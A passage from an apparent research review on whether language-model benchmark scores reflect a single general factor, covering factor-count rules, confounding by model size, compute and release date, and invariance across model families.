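Before counting factors, researchers usually rescale every benchmark to a variance of 1. A component with an eigenvalue of 4 then accounts for as much variance as four benchmarks. Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis is usually stricter, because it requires an eigenvalue larger than chance would produce.

Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis can give different numbers of factors for the same data. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the scores of nine models on six benchmarks had a second eigenvalue of 1.49, which is large enough to keep a second factor under Kaiser's rule. However, 65% of randomly shuffled versions of the table had a larger second eigenvalue, so parallel analysis rejected that factor.

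Kaiser's rule is even worse at excluding chance factors in a table as wide as the one Maimon and colleagues used. In random data with 60 models and 44 benchmarks, more than 15 components would have eigenvalues above 1. Some of their eight factors clearly did not arise by chance. Nine benchmarks have loadings of 0.78 or more on the first factor, which covers everyday language understanding. Other factors are weak. For example, the highest loading on "social and ethical judgment" is 0.38, so this factor explains at most 14% of the variance of any benchmark.

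To check that their eight factors were stable, the researchers removed 30% of the models. The factors rotated by less than 14 degrees, which suggests that the solution doesn't depend on a few unusual models. When the researchers extracted only six or seven factors, some of the eight merged. These checks don't establish that eight is the right number, and the researchers say they are not claiming to have found a uniquely correct level of detail.

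Finding eight factors is also compatible with a strong general factor. Maimon and colleagues treat their factors as uncorrelated. They favour rotations (ways of mixing the factors into new ones) that make each benchmark depend mainly on one or two factors. Such a rotation divides a general ability among all eight factors, so it no longer appears as a separate factor.

Parallel analysis has a different weakness. Its answer depends on the number of models, because chance produces smaller factors in larger samples. With 12 benchmarks, the largest eigenvalue in random data is typically about 1.6 for 96 models but only 1.1 for 4,000. A weak factor can therefore fail in a small study but pass in a large one. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Kearns found that five factors passed, and six after controlling for model size. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), up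 to three passed, even though the first explained almost 70% of the variance. A factor that passes is unlikely to be due to chance, but it can still be small.

### The range of models

A wide range of model quality makes the first factor look stronger, because strong models beat weak ones at everything. Take four invented models, two new and two old:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
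| New A | 80 | 70 |
| New B | 70 | 80 |
| Old C | 20 | 10 |
| Old D | 10 | 20 |

Within each pair, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at programming. But across all four models, the correlation between the two benchmarks is 0.95, and a component that weights them equally accounts for 97% of the variance. This component is useless for choosing between A and B, because both have the same value on it.

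The same thing happens with more benchmarks. If every pair of p benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variance is

(1 + (p − 1) × r) / p

Suppose that each score is the sum of a model's general level and a separate strength on that benchmark, and that both vary between models with a standard deviation of 5 points. Any two benchmarks then have a correlation of 0.5, and the first principal component of ten benchmarks accounts for 55% of the variance. If researchers add older and weaker models until the standard deviation of the general level reaches 15 points, the correlation rises to 0.9 and the share to 91%, even though the separate strengths vary as much as before.

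Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which helps explain high correlations even on benchmarks where current models differ. For example, METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025).

Krakauer tried to track the general factor over time using 39 models and 14 benchmarks. On the five benchmarks with the best coverage, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among those released in the following six months. For models released after that, the share was 64% on four of these benchmarks. Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all trained ever larger models on more data, then began to specialise in different skills.

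The evidence for this decline is thin. Each of the first two periods has only seven models with all five scores, and the 64% figure comes from four models. With seven models, an observed correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.97. Krakauer argues that general progress can't explain the decline, because each period is short. But models released in the same month can also differ greatly in quality. The first period includes both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest model in the five-benchmark sample. If models in the second period were closer in quality, the first component would have explained less of the variance even without any specialisation. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time in order of release, the first component's share stayed above 90% on four benchmarks throughout.

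Krakauer also subtracted the first component from the scores and found that the remainders were mostly negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off between skills that the general factor hides, but the subtraction alone would produce about the same average. The five benchmarks have almost equal loadings, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero. Five such sets of numbers with similar variances have an average correlation of about −0.25 whether or not there is a trade-off. Individual correlations could still be evidence of one, such as the −0.80 between GSM8K and the science benchmark GPQA.

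### The range of benchmarks

A factor's eigenvalue grows with the number of benchmarks that measure it, so researchers can enlarge a factor by adding more tests of the same skill. Nine of the 12 tests in Ilić and Gignac's study are parts of MMLU, which uses the same multiple-choice format throughout, and none of the 12 covers programming. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that a narrow choice of tests may have inflated their general factor. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the conflicting factor counts in the literature partly to this problem. It argues that the tests need to cover most of the relevant abilities before an analysis can reveal how those abilities are structured.

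Commonly used benchmarks give a strong first factor even when their subjects differ. When Epoch AI grouped benchmarks by subject, such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, the median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same group and 0.68 between benchmarks in different groups. The small gap suggests that subject-specific skills exist but affect the rankings much less than what the subjects have in common. However, some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and the wide range of the models' release dates raises both correlations.

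*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used a larger and newer sample of 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. The researchers concluded that many benchmarks measure the same thing, and built NeuroCognition, a set of tests adapted from those psychologists use on people.

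The overall NeuroCognition scores of ten models had a correlation of 0.86 with their average on standard benchmarks. In one part of NeuroCognition, Raven's matrices, a model must work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and complete it. Scores on the image version of these puzzles had a correlation of only 0.09 with the standard average. With ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7, so this is only a hint that the standard benchmarks miss a skill.

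*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence. It tested 54 open models from 23 families on text versions of 13 psychological tasks, which include repeating digits backwards, spotting a letter that matches one shown two steps earlier, and judging what a character in a story believes. The first component accounted for only 39% of the variance. By the formula above, 13 tests that correlate with each other at about 0.34 would give this figure. The average rank correlation on the leaderboard that Zhu analysed was 0.79.

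Parallel analysis kept two factors in the CogBattery data. To test whether the second was useful, the researchers left out one family at a time, fitted their equations to the other families, and predicted the missing family's score on each task from its scores on the other tasks. Adding the second component reduced the error by 3%, with a 95% interval from a 1.5% increase to a 15.7% reduction. The second factor may therefore be real but help little in predicting a new family's scores. When the researchers replaced the task scores with more specific measures of behaviour, parallel analysis kept only one factor.

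Some of the low correlations may reflect quirks of the tasks rather than separate abilities. In one task, models classify strings of letters and bet on their answers. Of the 54 models, 37 always placed the same bet, including one that classified 87% of the strings correctly. The analysis still gave two factors when this task was left out.

### Missing scores

In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 recent models on 133 benchmarks, but only 23% of the possible scores were available. They hid some of the known scores and tried to recover them using different numbers of factors, and two factors worked best. Two factors also explained more than 90% of the variation in the largest groups of models and benchmarks with no missing scores.

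There could still be more than two abilities. The average benchmark in the table has scores for about 20 models, and some have only eight. With so little data, a third factor could be real but too poorly estimated to improve predictions. Developers and leaderboard operators also don't test models at random, so popular models and benchmarks are overrepresented.

Another option is to use only models with complete scores, but this can leave a small and unusual sample. Zhu started with 421 model configurations and had all 12 scores for only 96. Several configurations can be the same model with different reasoning settings. Krakauer's main analysis used 19 of the 39 models and five of the 14 benchmarks.

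Filling in missing scores keeps more models in the analysis but adds assumptions. Ruan and colleagues estimate missing scores from the first component, which automatically strengthens that component, although they had very few scores to fill in. Epoch AI replaces each missing score with a weighted average of scores from the five most similar models. Averaging removes any special strength the model might have on the missing benchmark. If the similar models come from the same developer, it also makes that developer's models look more alike than they are.

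### One ability or many separate improvements?

Epoch AI used this method in its analysis of "Claudiness". It included only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounted for about half the variance, less than in most of the studies above. One likely reason is that its benchmarks were more varied, covering video understanding, games and computer use as well as science and mathematics. All the weights on the first component were positive and fairly similar. The 12 largest ranged from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond.

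The second component is of borderline significance. Its largest positive weights were on The Agent Company (0.42), which tests office work, two tests of computer use (0.37 and 0.35), and the factory-building game Factorio (0.33). It had negative weights on two visual benchmarks (−0.35 and −0.28) and the hardest FrontierMath tier (−0.26). The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Chance seems unlikely to sort models by developer so neatly, although the method for filling gaps could have exaggerated the division.

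Epoch AI offers two explanations for the much larger first component. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can only raise that ability, which makes their models better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but customers want models that can do many things, so developers improve all the abilities at once. A developer with more money and staff would then be ahead on most benchmarks even if progress on one did nothing for the others.

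The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early language models outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks after learning to predict ordinary web text.

Epoch AI considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is also evidence for this explanation, because they would need such data less if every skill improved together. But the spending is also compatible with the deep explanation being mostly right, if training on one kind of task improves many others.

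Epoch AI suggests that a better test would be an unusual benchmark that developers haven't trained for. The CogBattery tasks come fairly close, although some materials were public and could have appeared in training text. Models that did well on one task tended to do well on others, which would be surprising if every ability required separate work. But the correlations were much weaker than on standard benchmarks. These results suggest that a shared ability exists and that developers' efforts to improve on all the usual benchmarks at once make it look stronger than it is.

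The fine-tuning experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives more support to the deep explanation. If models differed mainly in how much their developers had worked on each skill, equal preparation should have weakened the first component, but that component became stronger. However, the experiment left out programming, a skill in which developers clearly specialise.

### Why a small factor can matter

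Suppose that 19 of 20 benchmarks depend on one ability and the last depends on an unrelated skill. This skill accounts for 5% of the total variance and has an eigenvalue of 1, so neither Kaiser's rule nor parallel analysis would keep it as a factor. The first factor would predict the other 19 scores well but would not predict the last one. If researchers replaced ten of the 19 benchmarks with tests of the unrelated skill, that skill would become the largest factor, even though the models had not changed.

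Prediction errors are therefore a better test of part 1 than a count of factors. Zhu predicted scores on four "economic" benchmarks, which test paid professional work and the use of software tools. Using three factors instead of one reduced the squared error by 0.037, on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. Two, four and five factors also did better than one. With methods based on decision trees, one factor did better than three, but these methods were less accurate overall.

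For a typical benchmark, a single factor works almost as well as several. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used two factors and recovered hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. Differences in testing software alone can change a score by more than 5 points, so the remaining error need not come from additional abilities.

The loss can be much greater for someone choosing between leading models. These models have similar values on the first factor, so a smaller factor may determine which is better at a particular task, such as operating a computer.

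## Does the largest factor measure capability, or model size and release date?

The models that score highest on the largest factor tend to be bigger and newer, and their developers usually used more compute to train them. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for model size, and that Ilić and Gignac mistook size for a general ability. This would be a problem for anyone who uses the factor to measure ability, but it would fit the single-axis claim, under which the main factor should follow the scale of training.

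### Removing the effect of size

Kearns analysed 4,395 models from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. The scores came from 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm, evaluating logical formulas and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64.

For each subtask, Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve relating the score to the logarithm of the parameter count. Size explained 12% to 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the subtask. Subtracting the curve's prediction from each model's actual score leaves a remainder that doesn't depend on size. The average correlation between these remainders was 0.48. Their largest component accounted for 49% of the variance, compared with 62% for the original scores.

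The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 makes size look less important than it is. If two subtasks have a correlation of ρ, and size explains the same share R² of the variance in each, the correlation after adjustment is

(ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

The adjustment reduces the variance that the subtasks share, but it also reduces the total variance of each. For the correlation to fall from 0.64 to 0.48, R² must be about 0.31, near the middle of the range Kearns found. Size therefore accounts for roughly half of the original correlation, which leaves far too much for the general factor to be only a proxy for size.

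The factor analysis leads to a similar conclusion. Kearns first fitted an ordinary latent factor model with five factors. The largest accounted for 72% of the variance that the five factors explain together, and the second for 16%. Log size explained just under half of the variation in the largest factor (an R² of 0.474), which Kearns points out is close to the best fit between size and any single subtask. Size explains only 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor according to Kearns, or about 36% based on the correlation that Zhu quotes.

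### Why the dominant factor split

Kearns then proposed a "structured capabilities model", which differs from the ordinary one in two ways. It includes size as a variable that influences the factors, and it transforms the scores to undo the S-shaped curve. Apart from constants for each subtask, the transformation is

log [(score − c) / (1 − score)]

where c is the score from guessing. In the proposed model the dominant factor is gone, and the three largest factors have 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. Kearns argues that including size reveals the general factor to be "illusory". A version with transformed scores but without the size variable shows otherwise.

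| Scores | Size included | Shares of the largest factors | R² of each with log size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% | 0.47, 0.42 |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.53, 0.37, 0.39 |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.38, 0.55, 0.42 |

The transformation split the dominant factor, and adding size changed almost nothing. The first two factors may have swapped places between the last two rows, since their shares are so similar. The factors in the proposed model still correlate with size, and the second does so more strongly (R² = 0.55) than the original dominant factor did (R² = 0.47). If the original factor counts as a proxy for size, the second factor should too.

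Kearns also compared the models using the Akaike information criterion, which favours models that make the data more probable and penalises extra parameters. With transformed scores, adding size reduced the criterion from 222,038 to 218,743, where lower is better. This is good evidence that size helps to predict scores, but a general ability that improves with size would give the same result. The version without size reproduced the correlations between subtasks slightly better, with a comparative fit index of 0.984 against 0.978, where 1 is perfect.

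The three factors could be real skills. The first depends most on simple tasks such as counting objects and reading tables, the second on logical deduction and on semantic tasks such as recognising sarcasm, and the third on tracking changes over several steps. They also begin to rise at different model sizes, and the third is mostly confined to the largest models. But a single ability that improves easy tasks before hard ones could produce a similar pattern, as with Ruan and colleagues' second component.

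The transformation, which should in principle correct for differences in difficulty, greatly magnifies small differences near the guessing rate. On a subtask with two options, going from 51% to 55% counts about as much as going from 75% to 92%. Most subtasks have 250 questions, so a model that guesses on two-option questions will typically score about 3 points above or below 50%. Among weak models, the transformed scores on hard subtasks may therefore be largely noise. This would weaken their correlation with scores on easier subtasks and could help produce a separate factor for the hard subtasks.

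Transforming scores doesn't always weaken the first factor. When Zhu applied a similar transformation to newer models and different benchmarks, the first factor's share rose from 74.5% to 91.8%. A general ability can also persist after a split into three factors, because Kearns's model allows the factors to correlate. If they correlate strongly, a single ability could account for most of what they share.

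### Predicting a subtask that the factors haven't seen

If the proposed factors are closer to real capabilities, they should predict performance on new tasks better. Kearns tested this by leaving out each of the 19 subtasks in turn and estimating the factors from the other 18. Kearns then estimated how the missing subtask depends on the factors, using the 80% of models with the lowest scores on it, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The table shows the mean squared error on the transformed scale.

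| Predictor | Average error | Without "temporal sequences" |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed model | 1.156 | 0.894 |
| Five principal components, as in observational scaling laws | 1.473 | 0.995 |
| Log size alone | 3.561 | 2.354 |

The proposed model had lower error than the other factor method on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error is not statistically significant (p = 0.637). One subtask, a puzzle about the order of events, accounts for 70% of that difference. The significance test treated the two sets of errors as unrelated, even though both methods predicted the same subtasks. A more sensitive test that pairs the errors by subtask gives a p-value of about 0.18, which is still not significant.

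Even a clear advantage for the proposed model would be hard to interpret. The model used latent factors, transformed scores and information about size, whereas the principal components came from raw scores alone. The advantage could therefore come from the transformation rather than from separating size from capability.

The error for size alone is more informative, because it is more than twice the error for the five principal components, which Kearns describes as another proxy for scale. If the components contained only information about size, they could not predict so much better than size itself. The test used all five together, so the first component might still be closer to a proxy for scale than the other four.

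### Removing the effect of release date

Newer models differ from older ones in much more than size. Using 19 models, Krakauer fitted a straight line to scores against release date on each of five benchmarks. Release date explained between 47% (on GSM8K) and 72% (on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond) of the variation in scores. After Krakauer removed these trends, all ten correlations between the benchmarks were still positive, averaging 0.71, so a model that scored unusually well for its release date on one benchmark usually did well for its date on the others too. The first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%, and it was still the only component that parallel analysis kept.

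Zhu did a similar analysis with much newer models. The developers of most leading models don't publish parameter counts, so Zhu could not repeat Kearns's adjustment and used release date instead. The data came from the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. The main results use the 96 configurations with complete scores.

Release date accounted for 50.5% of the variance in the first factor's scores (R² = 0.505). Removing the effect of date from every benchmark reduced the factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points. The 95% interval for this change runs from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point drop, so the data are compatible with no drop.

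The estimate also depends on which entries count as separate models. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each base model, leaving 89 models with complete scores, the first factor's share fell from 90.2% to 66.1%. Configurations of the same model have the same release date, so adjusting for date can't remove the differences between them.

Before the analysis, Zhu decided that a drop of at least 15 points would count as confirmation, and the main result fell 0.1 points short. Zhu had based this threshold on Kearns's 72% and 41%, mistakenly taking the difference between them as the effect of correcting for size. Zhu acknowledges the mistake in the final version but leaves the threshold unchanged.

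The change in the first factor's share of the common variance is a poor measure of how strongly the factor is associated with date. Suppose that only one factor existed and date explained half of its variation. Removing the effect of date would halve the factor's variance, but its share of the common variance would be 100% both before and after. Zhu had to extract three factors to calculate a share, although parallel analysis supported only one. The R² of 0.505 is a more direct measure and suggests that about half of the variation in the first factor is associated with date.

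The same problem makes the result for compute hard to interpret. For 58 models with known training compute, adjusting for date alone lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, while adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3 points. Zhu suggests this is because later models are also larger, so the two variables divide their common variance. But adjusting for both removes at least as much variance from every benchmark as adjusting for date alone. The share probably fell less because compute also explained some variation in the smaller factors, or because 58 models are too few for a precise estimate. In either case, the smaller drop doesn't show that compute matters less than date.

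When Zhu predicted scores on the four "economic" benchmarks, information about release date and scale explained 46% of the variation, while the average of a model's scores on the other benchmarks explained 77%. General performance therefore captures a good deal about a model that its age and scale don't, although the average could include the other three economic benchmarks when predicting each one.

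### When two tests of the same benchmarks disagree

Zhu also asked whether the economic benchmarks measure something distinct after adjusting for release date. Parallel analysis kept one factor in the adjusted data, so by the rule Zhu had chosen in advance, they don't. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. That factor correlated at 0.67 with one of the other two, so it isn't very distinct from general performance.

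The prediction test gave the opposite result with ridge regression, a linear method that keeps its weights small to avoid fitting noise. Using three factors instead of the average of the other benchmarks raised the explained variation from 77% to 81% and reduced the squared error by 0.037. With tree-based methods, the three factors increased the squared error, by 0.23 for random forests and 0.18 for gradient boosting.

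The reversal weakens the evidence for additional factors but doesn't eliminate it, because a flexible method with three inputs can easily fit noise in a sample of 96 models.

As Zhu explains, the structural and predictive tests can disagree without either being wrong, because they set different standards. In the unadjusted data, the second factor had an eigenvalue of 0.91, below the 1.57 needed to pass parallel analysis. A factor can fall well short of that threshold and still improve predictions a little. The average improvement was slightly larger for the eight non-economic benchmarks (0.048) than for the economic ones, so the test is not evidence that professional work requires a separate ability.

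### Size, compute and date

Kearns controlled for parameter count, while Zhu mainly controlled for release date. Neither variable is a substitute for training compute. Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-8B have almost the same number of parameters, but Alibaba used about 20 times as much compute to train Qwen3-8B because it trained on far more text, so adjusting for size would miss most of the difference in compute. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B came out on the same day, but the larger one took ten times as much compute, and adjusting for date would miss all of that difference.

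| Adjustment | Differences between models that remain |
|---|---|
| Parameter count | Amount of training text, data quality, design, post-training |
| Training compute | Data quality, design, post-training, balance of parameters and text |
| Release date | Everything that differs between models released together, including compute |

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimated the effects of compute and release date together, using the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The predictors were training compute, the developer and three release periods. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores. The release period accounted for at most 10%, both in the full sample and in smaller samples of major developers' models.

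Release date looks much less important here than in Zhu's data, probably because the samples differ. Mertens and colleagues included many small models that came out alongside large ones, and date can't explain differences between models from the same period. A model at the 95th percentile of compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th. They also divided two and a half years into only three periods, which hides any progress within each. Their analysis shows that the importance of date depends heavily on which models researchers include, although it covers a single benchmark and so can't show how compute and date affect a factor.

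### A problem for measurement and a prediction of the single-axis claim

Adjusting benchmark scores for model size or release date is like adjusting children's test scores for age. Among children aged 6 to 16, reading and arithmetic scores are strongly correlated, largely because older children are better at both. Adjusting for age shows whether good readers also tend to be good at arithmetic among children of the same age, but it doesn't show that the older children's skills aren't real. Kearns's own model treats size as influencing capabilities, and Zhu notes that adjusting for date removes real progress along with everything else that changes over time.

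The distinction matters most to people who want a benchmark to measure a particular skill. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks labelled as tests of different capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, often ranked the models as similarly as benchmarks with the same label did. Ranking the models by accuracy on BBQ, a social bias benchmark, gave an order closer to those from the reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias tests. The open models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Across such a wide range, almost any test that rewards general strength will put the models in a similar order.

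Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found the same problem in benchmarks that developers use as evidence of alignment with human preferences. They used the first principal component of 12 capability benchmarks as a "capabilities score". Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, had a rank correlation of 0.79 with this component and 0.80 with training compute. For Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, both correlations were about 0.62. Compute therefore predicted results on these supposed tests of alignment about as well as the capabilities score did, and a developer could improve its results just by training a larger model.

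For the single-axis claim, a general factor that follows scale is what one should expect. Under that claim, every score depends on the logarithm of effective compute, which is

log k + log N + log D + a constant

where k is the family's multiplier, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. If log N accounts for half of the variation in this sum and is unrelated to the rest, the general factor will have an R² of 0.5 with log size. Removing the effect of size will leave the variation in k and D, which still raises or lowers all scores together. Kearns's R² of 0.474 and remaining correlation of 0.48 are therefore compatible with a single axis, even though they count against the idea that the factor is just a proxy for size.

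The general factor should also rise with release date, because newer models tend to be trained with more compute and better methods, both of which increase effective compute. Models released at the same time still differ in compute and efficiency, which would explain why Krakauer and Zhu both found a strong first factor after adjusting for release date.

These results only weakly support the claim, because other explanations predict them too. In Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where each ability takes separate work, developers with bigger budgets would still train larger models and lead on most benchmarks, so the general factor would also correlate with size, compute and date.

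A stricter test would adjust for both compute and each family's multiplier. Researchers could estimate the multipliers from one set of benchmarks, then use them to adjust the scores on a second set. If the single-axis claim is true, almost no correlation should remain between benchmarks in the second set, except from shared question formats or leaked questions. A substantial correlation beyond that would mean that models differ in some broad way that compute and a constant multiplier don't capture, such as how much post-training each member of a family received.

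## Do all model families share the same factors?

Comparing the efficiency of two families makes sense only if a benchmark score means the same thing in both. Ruan and colleagues assume this in their first equation, which gives each benchmark one set of loadings for all families. The curves Gᵢ in the single-axis claim depend on the same assumption. Psychologists call this property measurement invariance, and they need it to compare countries or age groups on the same questionnaire.

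### One mathematics score, two meanings

*Position*, a paper that argues against giving AI systems human tests, quotes the standard definition of test invariance. A test is invariant if people with the same value of the latent factor have the same distribution of scores, regardless of group. For language models, this means that knowing a model's family shouldn't improve the prediction of its score once its capability numbers are known.

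Take two invented families whose mathematics scores depend on reasoning ability R:

Family A: score = 20 + 8R

Family B: score = 44 + 4R

The developer of family B trained its models on many problems like those in the benchmark. These models can solve some of the benchmark problems with little reasoning, so better reasoning adds less to their score. A score of 60 corresponds to a reasoning ability of R = 5 in family A but only R = 4 in family B.

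Suppose both families reach R = 4 with 10²² FLOPs, and R rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in compute. The B model scores 60, and an A model would need 10²³ FLOPs to match it. B looks ten times as efficient, although both families reach the same level of reasoning with the same compute.

Psychologists distinguish three levels of invariance. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* applies them to European survey data. The last column gives the equivalent of each level for model families.

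| Level | What must be the same in every family | What one can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which benchmarks measure which factor | Neither slopes nor levels |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How fast the factor rises with compute |
| Scalar | The benchmarks' intercepts as well | Levels too, and therefore multipliers |

Families A and B have different loadings (8 and 4) and different intercepts (20 and 44), so they reach only the lowest level.

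Qwen2.5 may not share the same factors as other families. Some researchers raised its mathematics scores with reinforcement learning even when the rewards were random or wrong, but such gains seldom appeared in Llama. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) concludes that Qwen2.5's pretraining text probably included questions from popular benchmarks such as MATH-500, which makes its results on them unreliable.

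Adding a factor can often restore invariance. If we treat practice on competition problems as a separate capability, the score may depend on reasoning and practice in the same way in both families. We can therefore describe the same data by saying either that the families have different factors or that there are more factors than we extracted.

### Comparing groups of fine-tuned models

In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences on the second Open LLM Leaderboard. Most of its entries are fine-tuned versions of popular base models. The researchers grouped 3,360 of the 4,576 entries by base model, which they identified mainly from names and parameter counts.

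Three principal components account for about 97% of the variance in scores on the six benchmarks across the whole leaderboard. Jin and colleagues then extracted three components from each group separately. Each group's components define a three-dimensional subspace of the six-dimensional space of scores, and most of the group's variation lies within it. A distance of 0 between two subspaces means they are identical.

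Of the eight most common base models, five had nearly the same subspace, with distances of 0.03 or less: Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B were close to each other but not to these five, and Qwen2.5-0.5B was far from all the others. The distances for 20 base models show the following pattern:

| Cluster | Base models |
|---|---|
| Within 0.09 of each other | Llama-2-70B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2-72B, Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Phi-3-14B |
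| Within 0.08 of each other | Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-1.5B |
| In neither cluster | Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2-0.5B, Qwen2.5-0.5B |

The clusters don't match the model families. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-70B are 0.29 apart, while Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B are only 0.02 apart. Differences between developers' training recipes therefore don't fully explain the clusters.

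Some of the differences may be noise. In the Qwen2.5-0.5B group, the third component accounts for 6% of the variance and the fourth for 5%, so a slightly different sample of models could reverse their order and change the subspace. In the Gemma-2-9B group, they account for 2% and 1%.

Upload date also matters. The subspace for models uploaded in 2023 is 0.26 away from the one for 2024, while the 2024 and 2025 subspaces are practically identical. Jin and colleagues connect this to the spread of training on test tasks.

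Even identical subspaces wouldn't establish invariance, because principal component analysis first subtracts each group's average and so would miss a family whose mathematics scores were all 15 points too high. The variation within a group also comes from how people tuned one base model, not from differences in pretraining compute. A mismatch between subspaces is therefore only indirect evidence against Ruan and colleagues' equations, which they fitted mainly to base models of different sizes.

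A prediction test shows more clearly what differs. Jin and colleagues hid half of the scores on three benchmarks for models tuned from Qwen2.5-14B, then estimated them using either the whole leaderboard or only those models. They repeated this for all 20 possible sets of three benchmarks. The table shows the average errors in percentage points, grouped by whether the hidden benchmarks included IFEval (instruction following) or the hardest problems from MATH.

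| Hidden benchmarks include | Error using all models | Error using the same group |
|---|---|---|
| Neither IFEval nor MATH | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| MATH only | 12.1 | 6.9 |
| IFEval only | 16.6 | 12.0 |
| Both | 20.3 | 14.2 |

When a model's IFEval and MATH scores are known, the rest of the leaderboard predicts its other scores as well as its own group does. The base model matters for predicting instruction following and mathematics. This could mean that the loadings differ, or that these two skills are separate factors that the other benchmarks barely measure and in which Qwen2.5-14B models happen to be strong.

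### Hierarchical component analysis

Jin and colleagues next tried to work out which capabilities influence which others. They made two hypotheses:

1. A few capabilities determine the benchmark scores through one set of loadings, which is the same for every base model.
2. Within each base model's group, the capabilities form a causal hierarchy. Its order is the same in every group, but the strength of each link can vary.

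With three capabilities, the hierarchy is

z₁ = e₁

z₂ = a·z₁ + e₂

z₃ = b·z₁ + c·z₂ + e₃

Here e₁, e₂ and e₃ are independent influences, such as different choices of tuning data. A positive c means that improving the second capability also improves the third. The links a, b and c can differ between groups.

Their method, hierarchical component analysis, has four steps:

1. In each group, find three weighted sums of benchmark scores that vary independently of each other. These are estimates of e₁, e₂ and e₃, in unknown order.
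2. Look for one sum whose weights are proportional in all groups. By the hypotheses, e₁ has this property because it equals z₁, and z₁ depends on the scores in the same way everywhere.
3. Remove the part of the remaining weights that points in the direction of z₁'s weights. What is left of e₂'s weights should now be proportional across groups too, which gives z₂. Repeat for z₃.
4. Try every way of ordering the sums, which makes 1,296 combinations for four groups, and keep the one that fits the hypotheses best.

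Adding some of z₁ to z₂ changes the links a and b but fits the scores equally well, so the method can't completely separate a capability from those before it. Jin and colleagues chose the mixtures that best matched individual benchmarks. The first capability matched BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), the second IFEval and the third MATH, so they named the capabilities general reasoning, instruction following and advanced mathematics.

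The link c from instruction following to mathematics is larger in the Qwen2.5 models (0.59 for 7B and 0.54 for 14B) than in the Llama models (0.27 for Llama-3-8B and 0.31 for Llama-3.1-8B). The researchers suggest that a model needs to follow instructions to understand a problem and format its answer correctly. But their instruction-following factor gives MATH a weight of 0.77, not far below IFEval's 0.93. A factor calculated partly from MATH scores tends to correlate with MATH, so the link needs independent evidence.

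### Does teaching instruction following improve mathematics?

To get such evidence, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on IFEval's prompts, with answers written by GPT-4. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the fitted links to the observed changes in scores. Gemma-2-9B has no entry there because it was not in the causal model.

| Base model | IFEval, before and after | MATH, before and after | MATH gain implied by the links |
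|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12%, 50% | 5%, 5% | about 9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33%, 50% | 23%, 28% | about 11 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36%, 55% | 29%, 32% | about 12 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16%, 63% | 13%, 12% | – |

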